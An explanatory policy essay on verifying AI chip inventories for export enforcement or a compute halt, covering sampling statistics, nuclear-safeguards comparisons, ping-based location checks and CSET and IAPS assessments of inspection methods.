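The companies that own the chips would write most of the entries in a registry, so somebody else has to compare the entries with the hardware. An inspector can choose entries from the list and ask to see the chips, which reveals any that the company declared but can't produce. The inspector can also look up the entries for chips chosen on the data center floor, to find any that the company never declared.

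Suppose a cloud company's inventory lists 3,600 chips at site A, 2,880 at site B and 720 in a warehouse. If the company secretly sells a 72-chip rack from site A, an inspector who looks for each listed chip can find that 72 are missing. If it instead buys an extra 72-chip rack on the black market and installs it at site B, every listed chip will still be there. To notice the extra chips, an inspector has to read serial numbers off the racks and check them against the list.

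An official who has only a license total can't check individual chips against it, because the total doesn't list them. The official can only count chips, and a company can meet the expected count by trucking the same chips from one site to the next between visits. An official who read the serial numbers at each site would recognize the repeated chips.

### How many chips to check

A script can collect every serial number at a site in minutes, but the operator could alter the software that reports them. A reliable check takes longer because an inspector has to find each chip and watch it respond to a challenge. Inspectors can do this for a random sample of the chips.

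Let f be the share of listed chips that are missing. A randomly chosen entry leads to a real chip with probability 1 − f, and n such entries all lead to real chips with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ,

and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 95 percent chance of finding a gap when 1 percent of the chips are missing,

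n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

which rounds up to 299.

| Share missing | Chips to check for P = 95% | Chips to check for P = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The size of the fleet doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 checks are enough for 10,000 chips or a million. But a halt can tolerate only a fixed number of missing chips, whatever the size of the fleet. The 325 H100s that a hidden run needs are 3.25 percent of a fleet of 10,000, and inspectors would have to check 91 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding one missing. In a fleet of a million, they are 0.0325 percent, and inspectors would have to check 9,217. Either way, the sample is about 0.9 percent of the fleet. For B200s it would be about 2 percent, because 143 of them provide as much compute as 325 H100s.

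The formula holds only if inspectors choose the entries at random after the company has submitted its list, and the company doesn't learn the choice early enough to fetch the missing chips. It also requires a fleet much larger than the sample. A small fleet needs somewhat fewer checks, about 260 instead of 299 for a site with 1,000 chips.

Each check also has to be conclusive. If a company can fool one check in ten, the sample has to grow from 299 to 332. If inspectors read only stickers and the company has put the right ones on replicas, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case, no sample is large enough to detect the replicas.

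Inspectors are most likely to break the assumption that they choose chips one at a time, because checking whole servers is quicker. Checking 38 eight-chip servers covers 304 chips, but if the missing chips left as complete servers, this counts as only 38 draws, and the chance of finding a gap falls from 95 to 32 percent. If they left as complete 72-chip racks, checking four racks gives a 4 percent chance.

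If an inspector checks a sample of 299 entries and finds no gaps, they can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the fleet is missing, but in a fleet of a million that could still be almost 10,000 chips. Gaps don't prove cheating. If honest clerical mistakes affect one entry in 200, a sample of 299 has a 78 percent chance of including at least one, so inspectors need time to follow up on any gaps they find.

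Inspectors can't find an unlisted chip by sampling from the list, so they have to sample from the data center floor, for example by picking racks and slots at random from a floor plan they have checked themselves. In a hall with 10,000 listed chips and 325 unlisted ones, checking 94 chips at random would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unlisted chip. A careful violator would keep unlisted chips in a building that inspectors didn't know about. To find them, officials would have to rely on other evidence, such as chip makers' records showing chips that nobody declared.

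### The comparison with nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used this kind of audit for decades to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Plant operators keep a running account of their uranium and plutonium. At regular intervals they measure what they have, and IAEA inspectors verify the measurements. The difference between the account and the measured stock is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

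MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock.

The same calculation works for chips. Suppose the cloud company starts a quarter with 7,200 chips, receives 720, sends 144 away for repair and destroys 16. Its account should show 7,760. If a physical count finds 7,748, 12 chips are unaccounted for.

Nuclear plants that handle powders and liquids almost never find that their measured stock matches their records exactly, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to pipes. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could be off by 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb. Chips are easier to check because each one is either in its slot or not. In this they resemble fuel assemblies, the metal bundles that go into a reactor, which carry their own numbers and which inspectors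 count one by one. At a plant that handles only such items, any difference between the count and the records calls for an explanation.

Serial numbers also keep errors from canceling out. If 12 listed chips were missing and 12 unlisted ones had taken their places, the total count would still match the inventory, but a comparison of serial numbers would show 24 discrepancies. Nuclear inspectors can't make this kind of comparison with plutonium oxide powder, because one gram is hard to tell from another.

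Other parts of the nuclear system would transfer well. The IAEA sets the time between inspections by how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon, which is about a month for separated plutonium. Under a halt, the time between inspections would depend on how long a hidden training run takes. Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras and tamper-evident seals so that inspectors don't have to measure everything again. Scher and Thiergart also propose cameras for data centers.

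Nuclear inspections also show that checking only what a country declares can miss what it hides. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program while inspectors regularly verified the material it had declared. The IAEA later sought broader rights to look for undeclared activity, and a halt would probably need similar rights from the start.

### How ping-based location verification works

Because visits are slow and expensive, several proposals would check a chip's location remotely. A ping is a short message that asks for a reply, and the time until the reply arrives limits how far away the sender can be. The procedure has these steps:

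1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known address, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, as in attestation, and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance, which puts the chip somewhere inside a circle around the landmark.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.
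6. The verifier compares that area with the address in the inventory.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* gives the bound in step 4 as

r = ½ × t × κ × c.

Here r is the radius of the circle, t is the round-trip time, c is the speed of light, and κ is the signal's speed as a fraction of c. The factor of one half is there because the signal travels out and back. In optical fiber κ is about two-thirds, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 100 kilometers to the radius.

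Suppose a landmark in Singapore pings one of the 10,000 H200s in Johor, just across the border, and gets a reply in one millisecond. The chip must be within 100 kilometers. If a smuggler had taken it to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away, the reply would have needed at least 26 milliseconds. Leaving a computer in Johor to forward the challenge wouldn't help the smuggler, because the message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

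An owner can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one proves very little. A reply that takes 200 milliseconds could have come from anywhere on Earth. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that regulators could treat such a wide range of possible locations as a warning sign. This seems reasonable for a smuggling investigation, which only needs leads, though a congested network could cause the same delay.

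### How precise a ping can be

Estimates of how precisely a chip can be located vary with the number of nearby landmarks. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a range from about 10 to 1,000 kilometers. In the tests for *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, the result was 79 kilometers for a B200 in a region with many landmarks and 298 kilometers for an older Nvidia V100 farther from such a region. CSET puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 kilometers), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so the method can't reliably distinguish neighboring data centers.

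Ping-based location is accurate enough to show that a chip has not gone to China, which IAPS treats as a separate and easier problem than locating a chip anywhere in the world. A census to verify a halt must identify the building each chip is in. A company could move 1,000 chips from a declared hall in Johor to a hidden one ten kilometers away without noticeably changing the pings.

A landmark much closer to the chips would help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes adding secure processors to AI chips, notes that precision can be very high when the landmark is nearby. Inspectors could install a landmark in each declared data center. But locating a chip to within one kilometer requires timing accurate to about ten microseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign its reply. An uncertainty of a tenth of a millisecond in the signing time adds ten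 kilometers of uncertainty to the chip's location.

GPS is far more precise, typically to within 3 to 100 meters, but it is easy to deceive. IAPS estimates that faking a GPS signal costs about $200, and the real signals often don't reach the inside of a data center. Pings are harder to fake, though a well-equipped violator could still do it in some cases. To draw smaller circles, a verifier might assume that messages travel at ordinary internet speeds, which are well below the limit for fiber because of detours and queues. IAPS warns that a violator could use private "dark" fiber to send replies faster than this, making a chip look closer than it is. Assuming the fastest possible signal avoids this problem but produces larger circles.

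### The key behind the ping

A ping locates whatever device holds the private key. If someone extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen and copied it to a computer in Singapore, the computer would answer in time and the chip would still appear to be in Singapore. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue and expect remote location checks to require better tamper protection than current chips have.

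People disagree about how serious this weakness is, partly because they have different opponents in mind. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is part of the die and very difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialized tools, which a smuggling ring may lack but a government probably wouldn't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly rates software-based pings as feasible in the near term but strongly tamper-resistant hardware as still a research problem.

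A physical fingerprint could replace the key, so a violator would have to imitate the chip's physical behavior, not just copy a number. Tee and Happel report in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that they recognized GPUs this way with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. The tests were too small to show much about whether the method could pick one chip out of a million.

The rest of the system is fairly cheap. IAPS estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and a system meant only to detect smuggling to a few countries would need fewer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), another IAPS report, notes that a basic prototype already works on H100s and that Nvidia could add the function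 to chips already in use through a firmware update.

Nvidia has its own tool for this, Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use it. According to Voltgrid News, the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Even if all of those were B200s, they would make up only about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refused. The tool's attestation works only on the B200's generation and the one after it, so it would not cover the H200s in Johor.

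### CSET's comparison of methods

In September 2026, CSET published the broadest comparison of ways to check where exported chips are. It sorted them into five categories:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings and methods based on the networks a chip connects to.

CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

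CSET then compared the two methods that qualified. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

Pings do well on this measure because, once the landmarks exist, another ping costs almost nothing, while every inspection requires somebody to travel. If a visit cost $5,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, four visits a year to each of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects would cost about $2.3 million annually. That is more than IAPS's estimate for running a ping system for several years. The gap should widen as companies install more chips, and CSET expects pings to scale better in the long term.

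The simulation supports a narrower conclusion than the number of scenarios might suggest, because it compares methods of catching smugglers, for whom chips are worth most when they are running. A chip that responds to a ping late or not at all may be broken, switched off or on a slow connection, so a detection by ping is only a lead that someone has to check in person. CSET therefore recommends inspections as a supplement, to follow up on the pings.

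CSET also acknowledges the limits of location verification, its preferred method. Pings are imprecise. They also can't show who is using a chip, so they would miss a Chinese company that rented chips in Johor. Well-resourced opponents might be able to fake a chip's location. The added cost would deter some smugglers, but CSET says it's impossible to know how many. It concludes that location verification would improve enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

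CSET suggests letting companies start with any method that meets the four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require the best one. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks, since a chip seller would have a conflict of interest. In a halt between the United States and China, each side would probably want landmarks that it controlled or had inspected.

### Methods usable within about a year

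The IAPS report on near-term methods describes checks that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce in about a year. The checks, which Avellar (2026) summarizes, cover where the chips are, who has them and how the holders use them.

IAPS lists on-site inspections, video inspections and pings as ways to check where chips are. On-site inspections are effective but take so much labor that IAPS would reserve them for high-risk exports. In a video inspection, an auditor directs someone at the site to walk around with a camera. This is cheaper but easier to stage, and a company could now use AI to generate the video. Pings give almost immediate information at low cost, but they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. IAPS would combine the three, using pings to find anomalies and then sending an auditor.

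IAPS includes video as an option, while CSET rejects it as insecure. They disagree mostly because they use different standards. IAPS considers a check useful if it makes cheating more expensive, even if cheating remains possible, while CSET wanted methods that met all of its criteria. CSET's standard is better for a halt. A video tour of the alleged Super Micro warehouse would have shown thousands of servers with convincing labels.

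Exporters would search company filings for a customer's hidden owners before a sale, and would check the stated use of the chips against the customer's actual business. Both checks are quick and need no access to the chips. Neither produces a count, but the ownership search could show officials which small holdings to add together.

Staffing limits all of this. The US administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but IAPS thinks this would not fully close the gap. Private auditors could do some of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

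### Which checks would still work in a halt

Export enforcement mostly concerns chips that are running, whose owners want to stay on good terms with their supplier. In a halt, many chips would be switched off, and some owners might want to cheat.

| Check | If the chips are off | If the owner refuses to help |
|---|---|---|
| Head count | Works | Works only if inspectors can force entry |
| Printed serial numbers | Works, but copied labels pass | Works only if inspectors can force entry |
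| Attestation on site | Needs a restart | Needs entry, power and someone who can run the servers |
| Pings | Fail | Fail |
| Video inspection | Works, but is easy to stage | Fails |
| Search of ownership and business records | Works | Works with public records |

Of these checks, pings lose the most value after a stop order. A chip that doesn't reply is normally suspicious, but officials expect no reply from a chip they have ordered shut off. If 9,675 of the chips in Johor were off and the other 325 were training a model in a hidden building without an internet connection, a landmark would get no reply from any of them.

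Inspectors could avoid this problem by having the operator restart the servers that hold a random sample of chips. A sample of 299 of the 10,000 chips would be spread over about 266 of the 1,250 servers. At about 10 kilowatts each, restarting all 266 together would take nearly 3 megawatts, but the operator could restart ten at a time while inspectors watched. The 80 chips in ten servers would need about a year to finish a run of 10²⁴ operations, so a restart of a few minutes carries little risk.

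It would be easier to check the inventory by pinging every chip just before shutdown. A ping takes less than a second, so a final round need not delay the shutdown much, even at the largest sites. Inspectors would then arrive to check a sample in person and seal the racks. On later visits to Johor, they could check about 313 seals instead of 10,000 chips. This method works only for chips that can answer a ping. For A100s, which cannot, inspectors would need to rely on labels and a few tests.

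An uncooperative owner is harder to deal with than a switched-off chip. A government can get a court order and send in the police inside its own territory, but inspectors abroad can only report that the owner refused, as BIS officers do when they rate a check "unverified". A treaty could treat refusal as a violation, so that the other side could at least act without proving where the chips were.

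In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a blogger writing as David (in Somerville) argues that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centers and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. He thinks better technical tools would matter mainly for letting the data centers restart. He says he is not an expert, but this seems right for location checks. Once operators restarted chips for permitted work, pings could again show which declared chips were roughly where they should be, and inspectors could concentrate on those that didn't respond.
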